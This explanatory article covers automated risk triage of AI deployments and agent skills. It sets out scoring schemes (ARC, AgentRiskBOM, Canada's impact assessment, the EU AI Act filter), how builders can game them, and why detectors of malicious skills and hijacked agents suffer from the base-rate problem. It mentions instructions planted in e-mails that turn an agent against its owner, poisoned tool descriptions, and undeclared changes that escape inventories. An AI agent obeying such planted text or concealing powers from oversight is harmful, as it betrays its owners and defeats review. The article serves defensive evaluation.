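# Automated risk triage of AI deployments when builders try to look low-risk

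## What risk triage does and what it means to game it

Risk triage quickly and automatically sorts AI deployments into tiers, usually low, medium or high risk. The tier determines how much scrutiny a deployment gets before people rely on it. A deployment is an AI system in use with a given purpose, set of tools, data access and permissions. Deployments also include add-ons that other people install, such as agent skills, which are packages of instructions and optional scripts that an AI agent loads to gain an ability. The builder is whoever designs, configures or publishes the deployment, and so controls much of the evidence used in triage.

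Organisations triage their AI deployments because they cannot examine them all. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half of them, 1,818, were in use or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*). Agencies marked 445, about an eighth of the total, as "high-impact", the class that must meet minimum risk-management rules (*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026, an unofficial reconstruction of the official list). Some agencies were behind even on this smaller group. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not finished the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, with a deadline of April 2026.

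Even automated checks cost enough that people ration them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which studies what agent skills expose their users to, covers 6,309 listings from two marketplaces because scanning every listing would have cost too much. In a small act of triage, the study deliberately left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and the ones nobody installs, which put no users at risk.

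### From intake form to release

In an invented case, a furniture retailer wants a customer-service agent that reads incoming e-mail, looks up orders and writes replies. Before the agent goes live, its builder fills in an intake form. *Intake requests*, product documentation from the software company ServiceNow, describes such forms as collecting a system's purpose, usage and associated risks. The forms support early screening but do not grant approval.

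The builder's answers are declared features, meaning facts the builder states about the deployment. Here the purpose is answering questions about orders, the tools are a mailbox and an order database, and the data are names, addresses and purchase histories. The autonomy field, which matters a good deal, records whether a member of staff sends each reply or the agent sends it alone.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents that organisations build for their own use, and it includes examples similar to both versions of the retailer's agent. A customer-facing agent that looks up answers to common questions is typically in the medium tier, since it remembers the session and may read internal documents. A customer-service agent that resolves tickets independently differs from it in a few fields on the form but is in the high tier, and a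 single high score is enough to put it there.

The tier then determines which controls apply. In ARC, medium-tier controls include limits on the agent's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. High-tier controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and sometimes board approval. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out a development lifecycle for agents, has lighter requirements for the lower tiers. Moderate-tier deployments rely on standard evaluations and automated monitoring, and low-tier ones may use "lightweight self-assessment".

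Suppose triage rates the retailer's agent as medium risk. The agent passes a standard set of automated tests and goes live on Monday without a reviewer having read its instructions. If triage had rated it as high risk, a reviewer would have read the files and tested how the agent handles difficult customers.

### What the sort can measure

Besides the form, triage can use artefact features, which are properties read from the deployment's own files, such as a code pattern or an instruction to copy messages to another address. Static analysis inspects a system without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the system in a controlled setting and records what it does. For the retailer's agent, static analysis would find the permission to send mail, and dynamic analysis would show whom the agent writes to when a test customer complains. Static analysis takes fewer resources but reveals little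 about behaviour that depends on what arrives in the mailbox. Dynamic analysis covers only the behaviour that the test provokes. Deployments chosen at random or by rule can also be audited. An audit is a closer check that takes more resources and can reveal a deployment's true risk.

Every sort makes mistakes, and four outcomes cover them. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 deployments of which 10 are malicious.

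| | Triage flags it | Triage lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious deployment (10) | 8 catches | 2 misses |
| Benign deployment (990) | 50 false alarms | 940 correct releases |

Four rates describe this table:

- The base rate is the share of all deployments that are malicious, here 1%.
- Recall is the share of malicious deployments that triage flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign deployments that triage flags: 50 out of 990, or about 5%.
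- Precision is the share of flagged deployments that are malicious: 8 out of 58, or about 14%.

Precision comes out so far below recall because malicious deployments are rare.

### Hazard and malice

The table sorts deployments by whether someone intends harm, but the intake form mostly measures hazard, which is how much harm a system could do given its authority (its tools, data and permissions). Malice depends on what the builder wants. Triage schemes often call both hazard and malice "risk", which makes it hard to say what a high tier means.

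*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) considers only hazard. It proposes an inventory of an agent's delegated authority: how autonomously it acts, which tools it may use, what it remembers, what its credentials give it access to, and where a human has to approve. One of its risk categories is "unsafe external action", such as sending an e-mail. Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents, and seven fell in the high-risk zone, which combines high autonomy with powerful tools. They call the zone a "review-priority signal" and not a safety verdict.

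A second agent could have the same mailbox and database as the retailer's agent, but a builder who wants to harvest customers' addresses. If both builders describe their agent's authority truthfully, their forms match and the agents get the same hazard score. Refining the score can't separate them, because the difference is in what the builders intend to do with the access. The honest builder's agent still deserves its high score, because it can leak data by accident, and an outsider can plant instructions in an e-mail that make it use its authority to harm its owner. Dutta and Moharir design for attackers of that sort, who poison documents and tool descriptions or exploit loose credentials. They don't list the person who fills in the inventory as a possible attacker, and they acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

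Confusing hazard with malice also makes it harder to judge how well triage is working. A powerful agent from an honest builder belongs in the high tier because it is hazardous, even though the builder means no harm. A team that counts only malicious builders as correct detections will conclude that its high tier is mostly false alarms, and may loosen the rule. The opposite mistake is to treat a low hazard score as evidence that the builder is trustworthy.

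### Three kinds of builder

Gaming triage means changing the evidence it relies on to get a lower tier without lowering the real risk. If the retailer's builder removes the agent's ability to send mail and has staff send it instead, the tier and the risk both fall, as they should. Stating on the form that staff approve every reply when nobody does is gaming, because it lowers the tier but leaves the risk unchanged.

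The builder may have believed that false answer, given it to skip a slow review, or given it to hide an agent meant to steal.

Honest scoring errors blur the tiers, but they have no particular tendency to favour the most dangerous systems, and clearer definitions or a second scorer will reduce them. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC, since users can interpret the same rubric differently. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two different formulas. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73 where 1 would mean the same order, but the formulas gave the same label out of five only 46% of the time. The sample is small, but both formulas used identical declarations, so any disagreement between people filling in the forms would add to the inconsistency. FedScoop also found substantial variation between federal agencies in which uses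 they disclose as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone accounts for 215 high-impact uses, by Global Government Forum's figures, though it has only about a tenth of all listed uses. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in risk, since a department that treats patients has more ways to cause harm.

Builders who understate risk out of self-interest consistently make their systems look safer than they are. They mean no harm but want less paperwork, and the rules often leave the judgement to them. Article 6 of the European Union's AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, lets a provider (roughly, the builder) conclude that its own system is not high-risk even when the system falls in a listed sensitive area. One permitted ground is that the system performs only "a narrow procedural task". The provider has to document that assessment and register the system.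 Classification also depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider writes in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk category by describing the purpose selectively. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to prevent this by giving no weight to terms of service that rule out high-risk uses if the provider's examples and marketing promote them.

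American agencies have similar discretion. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, they put 110 systems in a category called "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", or one for every four they classed as high-impact. Those decisions may all be right, but the count alone can't show whether they are, which is a general problem with self-classification. If builders do understate risk, the errors should cluster just below a tier boundary, because a small change of wording saves the most work there.

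Penalties can deter such builders to some extent, because they have reputations and businesses to lose. Article 80 of the AI Act treats them differently from providers that misclassify a system by mistake. An authority that finds a wrong classification orders the provider to correct it, and fines follow if the provider does not comply. A provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements faces fines for the misclassification itself. Nobody yet knows how well this works for the listed areas, because their high-risk rules apply only from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025; timeline updated by its research service in October 2026).

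Malicious builders pose a different problem because they want a harmful system in the low tier and can choose its stated purpose, wording and file structure to get it there. The resulting errors tend to be the most damaging ones, since builders with the most to hide gain the most from looking harmless. Malicious builders can also learn to include features that distinguished safe systems a year earlier. Fines do little to deter a publisher who can drop one account and open another. Overall accuracy also barely changes when triage fails in this way. In the table above, triage classifies about 948 of 1,000 deployments correctly, and it would still classify about 940 correctly if all ten malicious builders learned to evade it.

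### What it would mean for triage to survive

A triage scheme must pass three tests to be worth running, though it can miss some malicious builders. It may pass one test and fail another.

A triage scale passes the ranking test if its tiers still put riskier deployments above safer ones among builders who game them. Good performance on old cases doesn't establish this, because the builders in those cases may not have known the rule or had a reason to respond to it. A scale can also fail before anyone games it if it doesn't separate deployments enough. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined a marketplace's safety ratings for software engineering skills and found that 81.9% were Good, 18.1% were Average and none were Poor. The skills may have been that safe, but marketplace ratings of this kind mainly judge the static quality of a skill's files, and a reviewer can't use an empty bottom grade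 to find the worst skills.

Triage passes the workload test if the flagged pile stays small enough for people to review properly. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of reassuring properties should offset a single dangerous one, which is a reasonable view of hazard, but such caution makes the pile larger. When they applied ARC to typical profiles of seven types of agent, four came out high risk, three medium and none low. These profiles are illustrative, and a real organisation's mix will differ. Still, triage that puts more than half of deployments in the top tier saves reviewers little time, and tired reviewers are likely to skim.

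The test for the low tier is whether the risk remaining among the deployments that triage let through is both known and tolerable. Reviewers learn triage's precision through ordinary work because they open what it flags, but they do not learn its recall because nobody reviews the deployments it misses. The two misses in the table are known only because the table is invented. To estimate the real number, someone has to audit a sample of deployments that looked fine, which requires a list to sample from. European lawmakers kept such a list when they cut paperwork in July 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 simplifies the registration of systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk, but does not abolish it, and national authorities can still ask for the written assessment.

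How much harm the missed agents could do matters more than their number in judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Two malicious agents are a nuisance if they can only read a retailer's public furniture catalogue, but may be too many if they can send messages to every customer in the retailer's name.

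## How a tier is computed from what the builder declares

A single false answer can determine the tier in some schemes and barely affect it in others, depending on how the scheme combines answers. ARC is a useful first example because Liu and colleagues published a rule short enough to apply by hand.

### Twelve scores in ARC

A risk officer or the developer may fill in ARC. They first choose one of seven agent types, such as coding assistant or tool-using agent, and tick its basic abilities on a checklist that doesn't affect the tier. They also pick an autonomy level from 1, where a person directs every action, to 5, where the agent works alone and people can only watch.

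They then score the agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

- Five describe the agent's powers: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, the actions it may take, the systems it can reach and its control over other agents.
- Three describe how harm could unfold: how widely it could spread, whether one action sets off others, and whether anyone can undo it.
- Four concern information: what the agent remembers, how sensitive its data are, what harm could come from combining them, and by how many routes data can leave.

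Each score has a short written definition. For data sensitivity, 1 means public data, 2 means internal or confidential data, and 3 means data that the law regulates or that the organisation guards most closely. The twelve scores and the autonomy level give the tier:

- High, if any dimension scores 3 or the autonomy level is 5.
- Medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- Low, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

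Under this rule, the average never separates low from medium, although Liu and colleagues include it for that purpose. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already rules out the low tier. The highest of the twelve scores therefore determines the tier, except that full autonomy always makes the tier high. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 lift a "borderline" agent to medium, but Liu and colleagues do not define "borderline".

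ARC uses the maximum score so that many harmless properties cannot hide a dangerous one. For example, its decision-support profile describes a system that advises people, such as doctors, who make the final decision. The system scores 1 on eight dimensions, 2 on three, and 3 on data sensitivity, because some systems of this type handle medical or financial records. The total is 17 and the average is 1.42. A rule that used only the average, with the same cut-off of 1.5, would put the system in the low tier, but ARC puts it in the high tier because of the single 3.

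That tier depends entirely on the data-sensitivity answer. If the builder enters 2 instead, the total falls to 16, the average to 1.33 and the tier to medium, even though the system and the other eleven answers are unchanged. The seven profiles that Liu and colleagues scored vary considerably in how many answers the tier depends on.

| Agent type | Average | Tier | Answers that keep it there |
|---|---|---|---|
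| Autonomous | 2.33 | High | Four 3s and autonomy level 5 |
| Tool-using | 2.08 | High | Two 3s |
| Physical, such as a vehicle | 1.92 | High | Four 3s and autonomy level 5 |
| Decision support | 1.42 | High | One 3 |
| Transaction | 1.25 | Medium | Three 2s |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 1.17 | Medium | Two 2s |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | Medium | Two 2s |

A builder who understates one answer about a self-driving vehicle still gets the high tier, because several other answers also give it. Taking the maximum tier across answers protects best against gaming when a system is dangerous in many ways. Liu and colleagues designed it for systems whose danger is concentrated in one property, where it protects poorly.

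The rule also makes a low tier harder to check than a high one. A reviewer can confirm a high tier by finding one answer of 3 that is true, but has to establish that all twelve answers are true to confirm a low tier.

### Where honest scorers disagree

The rubric's definitions can support different scores for the same deployment, as with the retailer's customer-service agent. Suppose that staff approve each reply and that every dimension except how widely harm could spread scores 2 or lower. For that dimension, the rubric assigns 1 to "single user or small scope" and 3 to "enterprise-wide or public-facing". The builder could defend a 1 because a bad reply reaches one customer, or a 3 because the agent writes to the public. That choice determines whether the tier is medium or high.

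Liu and colleagues had no reason to understate risk, but their own examples still fit the rubric poorly. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but score them 1 for the actions they may take, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". Authority to execute transactions in full should score 3, which would move the profile from medium to high. They also expect code autocomplete tools to be in the low tier, but their scores put one in medium because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

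Small errors add up under this rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful scorer wrongly enters a 3 on each dimension 2% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong 3 among twelve answers is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, so roughly a fifth of medium-risk agents would be placed in the high tier by mistake. Honest mistakes therefore tend to enlarge the high tier, but it will still lack the systems that most need to be there if their builders game the form.

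ARC collects some information that could expose a careless false answer. The form has a box for access to regulated data, which affects the controls that ARC recommends but not the tier. An organisation could easily compare that box with the data-sensitivity score and query any form where they conflict. This check would not catch someone who made sure their false answers were consistent.

### What the ARC tiers save reviewers

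The seven profiles can be used to estimate roughly how much review work the tiers save. If the types were equally common, the four high-tier ones would make up 57% of the organisation's agents, and all of those would still need a full review. If a medium-tier review took a fifth of the effort of a high-tier one, the total effort would be (4 + 3 × 0.2) / 7, or about 66% of that needed to review every agent fully. Even if medium-tier reviews took no effort, the saving could not exceed 43%. An organisation with many simple assistants would save more.

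The low tier is probably close to empty in practice. To reach it, an agent must keep no memory, handle only public data, wait for a person to approve every action, and score 1 on the other nine dimensions. Remembering the current conversation is enough to make an agent medium risk. Many useful agents call outside services, which Liu and colleagues note is a defining property of tool-using agents. It is also one of the two properties that put them in the high tier.

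Because almost no deployments are rated low, malicious builders can't easily get into a class that nobody monitors. The best they can usually hope for is medium, which still brings a kill switch and enhanced monitoring, but not outside validation. Whether the lack of validation matters depends on whether someone actually reviews the monitoring results.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too strict. For example, they regard software that listens to consultations in Britain's National Health Service and drafts the notes as high-risk but very useful. They reply that early warnings help developers build in safeguards, and that products which ignore governance will fail once the rules become binding. That is a fair answer to a developer who wants to comply, but it doesn't address the incentive that strictness creates. The more a high tier demands of builders, the more they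 gain by leaving out the one answer that triggers it.

The ARC paper acknowledges that scoring is subjective, that ARC assesses an agent at only one point in time, that it may become outdated quickly, and that it currently works best for finance and healthcare. The paper recommends repeating the assessment when an agent's abilities, tools or setting change. It does not list a scorer who wants a lower tier among the limitations.

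### AgentRiskBOM's inventory and its two formulas

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that a buyer can look for known flaws. Dutta and Moharir extended the idea in June 2026 to what an agent is allowed to do. AgentRiskBOM combines six inputs into a score out of 100:

- the agent's autonomy level
- the risk of its most powerful tool
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to outside systems
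- how long it remembers things
- weak governance, such as missing logs, no emergency stop, overbroad credentials or powerful tools that nobody has to approve

The governance input differs from the others because it gives builders credit for safeguards. Declaring an approval step lowers the score, and writing that step in a file is much less work than having staff carry it out. ARC doesn't score safeguards separately, although human supervision lowers its autonomy score.

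The same declarations can produce very different review queues, depending on whether a team reviews every agent in the high-risk zone for autonomy and tools or only those with an overall score of "High" or above. Seven of the 13 open-source agents fell in the high-risk zone, but only AutoGPT, with 71 points, reached the "High" band. The other twelve fell in the two bands between "Low" and "High".

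The two scoring formulas ranked the 13 agents in a similar order but gave the same label to only six of them. This can happen because labels depend on cut-offs. If one formula gives every agent ten points more than the other, the order is identical, but several agents may cross into a new band. The order is therefore safer to use. A team with time for five reviews can start at the top of the list and ignore the labels. Regulators and companies still need labels, however, because their rules attach duties to tiers. Dutta and Moharir conclude that human reviewers should help to calibrate the cut-offs, and that the score should guide triage rather than certify anything.

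The correlation of 0.73 between the two rankings measures how closely they agree, not how accurate they are. Both formulas used inventories the researchers filled in from public documentation, and nobody knew which of the 13 agents, if any, would cause harm. If an inventory left out a tool, neither formula would count it, and the two rankings could still match perfectly.

Dutta and Moharir find that AgentRiskBOM makes 100% of the modelled risk categories visible, compared with about 10% for a software bill of materials. However, they count a category as visible if the inventory has the fields a reviewer would need to notice it, even if the entries in those fields are false.

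### Why a perfect test of declared changes leaves undeclared ones open

AgentRiskBOM can also compare two versions of an agent's inventory, and Dutta and Moharir tested how well this reveals new powers. They made up to three random edits to each of the 13 inventories. Each edit added a tool, widened a permission, raised the autonomy level, extended the memory, switched off logging, removed an approval step or changed the model's supplier. The comparison program found all 33 edits and correctly identified the type of each.

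This helps an honest team. Suppose an engineer at the furniture retailer gives the agent a refund tool and records it in the inventory. The program flags the change before release, so a reviewer can ask whether anyone agreed to it. Without the program, a reviewer might miss the new tool among hundreds of lines in an update.

The result does not carry over to a builder who conceals a change, because the researchers edited the inventories and not the agents. The program only compares the old inventory with the new one, and the researchers made the two differ in every test. If a builder adds the refund tool without updating the inventory, the agent's actual powers change but the inventory stays the same, so the program reports no change. Its recall for undeclared changes is zero by design, and a test with 3,300 edits of the same kind would not alter that. Dutta and Moharir claim complete recall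 only for changes that appear in the inventory.

Some of the inventory's fields, such as hashes of the agent's prompts and tool descriptions, could narrow the gap if someone other than the builder fills them in. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it almost always changes when the text does. A platform that recomputes the hashes from the running agent will notice an undeclared edit to the prompt, but hashes supplied by the builder are only as trustworthy as the rest of the form. Even an independently computed hash shows only that the text changed, so a reviewer still has to find out whether the change matters.

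For many current agents, a reviewer who suspected a false inventory would have little record of past behaviour to check it against. Dutta and Moharir scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from an agent's logs and other records. Coding agents scored highest, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.

Dutta and Moharir argue that their sample is enough to show the format fits several types of agent, but say that agents inside companies may need more fields. They leave it to other controls, such as monitoring and attestation (independent proof of what is running), to confirm the declarations are true.

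### Adding up points in Canada

Canada's federal government has used a scheme based on declared answers since 2019. Departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as those about a benefit or permit. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk.

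The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 are for data and up to 52 for the impact on people and the environment, with the rest spread over the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of their 77 points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

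A hypothetical project with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, it falls just short of the 80% needed for a deduction, and the project stays at Level III. With 62 points it gets the deduction, which lowers the risk score to 80.75 points, or 48%, and moves the project to Level II. One point for a promised safeguard can thus change the level, so an official close to the threshold has a reason to interpret the mitigation questions generously.

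Away from the boundaries, a summed score is much less sensitive to any one answer than ARC's maximum. A risk question is worth 2.6 points on average, or about 1.5% of the total. About eight answers of average weight would have to change to move a project from the middle of Level III to Level II. But the answers are not independent. Sixteen of the questions are about data, and one false claim, such as that a system uses no personal information, could lower the scores on several of them at once.

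Adding up the answers makes a single lie less effective, but it can also hide a serious danger. A project with the maximum score for data and zero everywhere else would reach 33%, which is only Level II. No real project would score that way, but the example shows the problem Liu and colleagues were trying to avoid.

The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. A team that hasn't looked into a risk can therefore answer honestly and still get a lower score than a team that looked and found one, which gives teams a reason not to look.

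The Canadian process has checks that a private form usually lacks. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They must publish the final version, so journalists, unions and the people affected can read the answers and object. Departments should also be ready to produce documents that support their answers. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) discusses peer review for Levels II to IV by, for example, academics or experts from another government body, so only projects above Level I appear to get this review.

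According to the web page for an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* questionnaire, the answers stay on the user's own computer, where the government can't see them. A published Level II result therefore doesn't show whether the team got it on the first try or after changing some answers. Teams often have legitimate reasons to change answers, such as a misread question or an improved design. Saving every completed run would let a reviewer see which answers changed and ask why.

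Officials have also updated the criteria, requirements and scoring since 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). These revisions can correct weaknesses that users discover, but they also mean that two projects assessed years apart may have the same level for different reasons.

### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses no score for the systems on its list of sensitive uses, which is in Annex III and includes recruitment and credit scoring. A listed system is high-risk by default, but its provider can exempt it through what lawyers call the Article 6(3) filter. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a law firm's memo from July 2026, the system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meet at least one of four conditions:

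- It performs only a narrow procedural task. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for one of the listed uses.

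Here one favourable condition is enough to lower the tier if the provider also judges the risk of harm to be insignificant, whereas in ARC one bad answer is enough to raise it. A single answer can also force the tier up here, because a system that profiles people can't use the filter.

A provider might try to split a high-risk system into parts that each look procedural. Paul, Weiss report that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address this by requiring an agentic system to pass the filter as a whole, even if some of its elements would pass alone. Freshfields note a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. ARC similarly gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member.

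The European Commission also resolves ambiguity in the opposite direction from Canada, against the provider. If a provider presents a system as suitable for all sorts of purposes and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. A provider can still give a specific but false description, but it has to match the manuals, contracts and advertising. This constrains an ordinary company, because a product that it can't advertise for recruitment is hard to sell to recruiters. It constrains a malicious builder much less, because that builder was never going to advertise the harmful use.

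The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026, and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

For AI built into regulated products, lawmakers have added a test that does not depend on the stated purpose. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), a system used solely for convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An engineer can investigate the effects of a failure without trusting the manufacturer's account of what the component is for. The filter for Annex III has no comparable physical test, and it would be hard to devise one for a system that ranks job applicants.

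The European Commission describes the assessment as the provider's responsibility, with national market surveillance authorities supervising. The provider has to document the assessment and register the system, but nobody has to approve the conclusion in advance.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for systems that pass the filter. Paul, Weiss report that the Council and Parliament kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected. However, the EU deleted two items that the Act's original 2024 text required providers to submit: a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and a list of the member states where it is available.

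Providers still have to describe the intended purpose and name the condition they rely on, but the public no longer sees their reasoning, which makes weak cases harder to spot. With the summaries, an official or a journalist could have read through the entries and picked out the ones that made no sense. Now an authority has to request the full assessment, and it must choose which ones to request based on little more than a purpose and a condition. The register also omits any system its builder never registered, so the authorities would have to find that system some other way.

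## How the rarity of malicious systems sets the cost of errors

Reviewers who can inspect only some deployments need to know what share of the flagged ones are malicious. That share depends on how common malicious deployments are, as well as on recall and the false-positive rate.

Let π stand for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. If triage sorts N deployments, the flagged pile holds πrN malicious ones and (1 − π)fN benign ones. Dividing the malicious part by the whole pile cancels N and gives Bayes' rule for precision:

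precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the invented table of 1,000 deployments, the rule gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.05), or 14%, the same as counting did.

The rule is easier to use in odds form. Before triage, the odds that a deployment is malicious are π to 1 − π, and a flag multiplies them by r/f. In the invented table, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the multiplier is about 16, so the odds that a flagged deployment is malicious are roughly 1 to 6. If a developer's scanner already finds 80% of malicious deployments, finding more can raise the multiplier by at most a quarter, because recall can't exceed 1. Reducing false alarms has no such limit, since every halving of f doubles the multiplier.

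### Axelsson's warning about false alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. The article begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

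Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day, with each break-in leaving traces in ten records. Even if detection software flags all 20 of those records, also flagging 1 in 100,000 harmless records makes a third of its alarms false. Flagging 1 in 1,000 makes about 98% of them false.

Nobody in computer security had studied how many false alarms an operator will tolerate, so Axelsson assumed a limit of one false alarm for every true one, and thought even that was generous. Research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting the device by that point. Several of the detection systems with published test results had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times the required rate, though a few came close to it. Axelsson concluded that developers should compare false alarms with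 the number of break-ins they expect to catch, not with the huge number of harmless events.

Security researchers often cited the base-rate fallacy, but some still committed it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found the fallacy in 10% of them and unsuitable performance measures in more than half. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77% agreed that the fallacy is frequent in the field.

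Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false-alarm rates had improved about tenfold at best since Axelsson's article, while data volumes had grown faster. Using one organisation's network traffic from 2011, a false-positive share of 0.37%, and a rate of 12 alerts cleared per analyst per hour, Erbacher calculated that each shift would need almost 37,000 analysts.

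Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained models to detect malicious uses of ordinary system commands. The models averaged over 99% on both precision and recall in testing, but produced far more false alarms than expected on a live stream of commands. Stamp traced this to the low base rate of malicious commands.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of software that detects compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained gives an attacked session a higher score than a normal one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacked, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, and if 0.1%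 were attacked, only 0.4% would be.

### A hundred thousand agent skills

For agent skills, published studies supply all three inputs to the formula. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The table applies its results for two of them to 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious. One is Cisco's open-source scanner with its default settings. The other is the paper's own pipeline, which adds evidence from a test run and a language model's assessment.

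| | Default scanner | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the test | 73 of 80 (0.91) | 68 of 80 (0.85) |
| False alarms in the test | 33 of 60 (55%) | 5 of 60 (8.3%) |
| Precision in the test | 69% | 93% |
| Malicious skills found, of 160 | 146 | 136 |
| False alarms, of 99,840 benign skills | 54,912 | 8,320 |
| Precision among 100,000 skills | 0.27% | 1.6% |

The pipeline's precision drops from 93% in the test to 1.6% among the 100,000 skills, although the pipeline is unchanged, because malicious skills are much rarer there. In the test, 57% of the skills were malicious. Among the 100,000, the odds that a skill is malicious are 1 to 624 before any scan. A flag from the default scanner multiplies those odds by only 1.7, to 1 to 376, so it carries little information. A flag from the pipeline multiplies them by about 10, to 1 to 61.

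The multiplier would have to be 624 for half the flags to be correct. With recall of 0.85, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.14%, roughly one-sixtieth of the pipeline's.

The pipeline would still help reviewers. It would cut the number of skills they have to check from 100,000 to about 8,500, including 136 of the 160 malicious ones. But a marketplace that automatically blocked every flagged skill would shut out 61 honest builders for each malicious one.

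Better scanners narrow the gap. The best one tested in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had recall of 0.93 and a false-positive rate of 6.3%, which would give a precision of 2.3% here. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 620 of about 150,000 public skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. That is a precision of 65% and implies a false-positive rate of about 0.15%, so the target is achievable. But the scanner's recall in that setting is unknown, because nobody reviewed the roughly 149,000 skills it did not flag. It may have avoided false alarms partly by flagging only the clearest cases.

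### How uncertain the inputs are

Sixty benign samples are too few to measure a small false-positive rate. Five false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate from 2.8% to 18% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts the pipeline's precision between 0.7% and 4.7%. Even zero false alarms in 60 would leave a true rate of 5% plausible. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-positive rate is below 0.14%, a tester would need to scan about 2,200 benign skills without a false alarm. The default scanner's false-positive rate is also uncertain, but its precision stays below 0.4% across the whole confidence interval.

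The choice of benign samples affects the result too. Truong-Le and colleagues took two-thirds of their benign skills from a public list and did not check those skills themselves, so some of the "false alarms" may have been correct. Even when every label is right, the kind of benign sample matters. At the same 2% attack rate, the detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a precision of 11.7% when the other sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% when they were harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks. Marketplaces contain plenty of such lookalikes. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills and inspected the highest scorers, most of which were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners.

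The base rate is even harder to determine. Liu, Chen and colleagues call their 157 cases a lower bound, because they confirmed a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved during a short test run. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 skills that had looked suspicious but passed, and found that 1.9% contained attacks the test had missed. This suggests about 80 more malicious skills and a base rate of 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If all such skills were malicious, the base rate would be about 4%.

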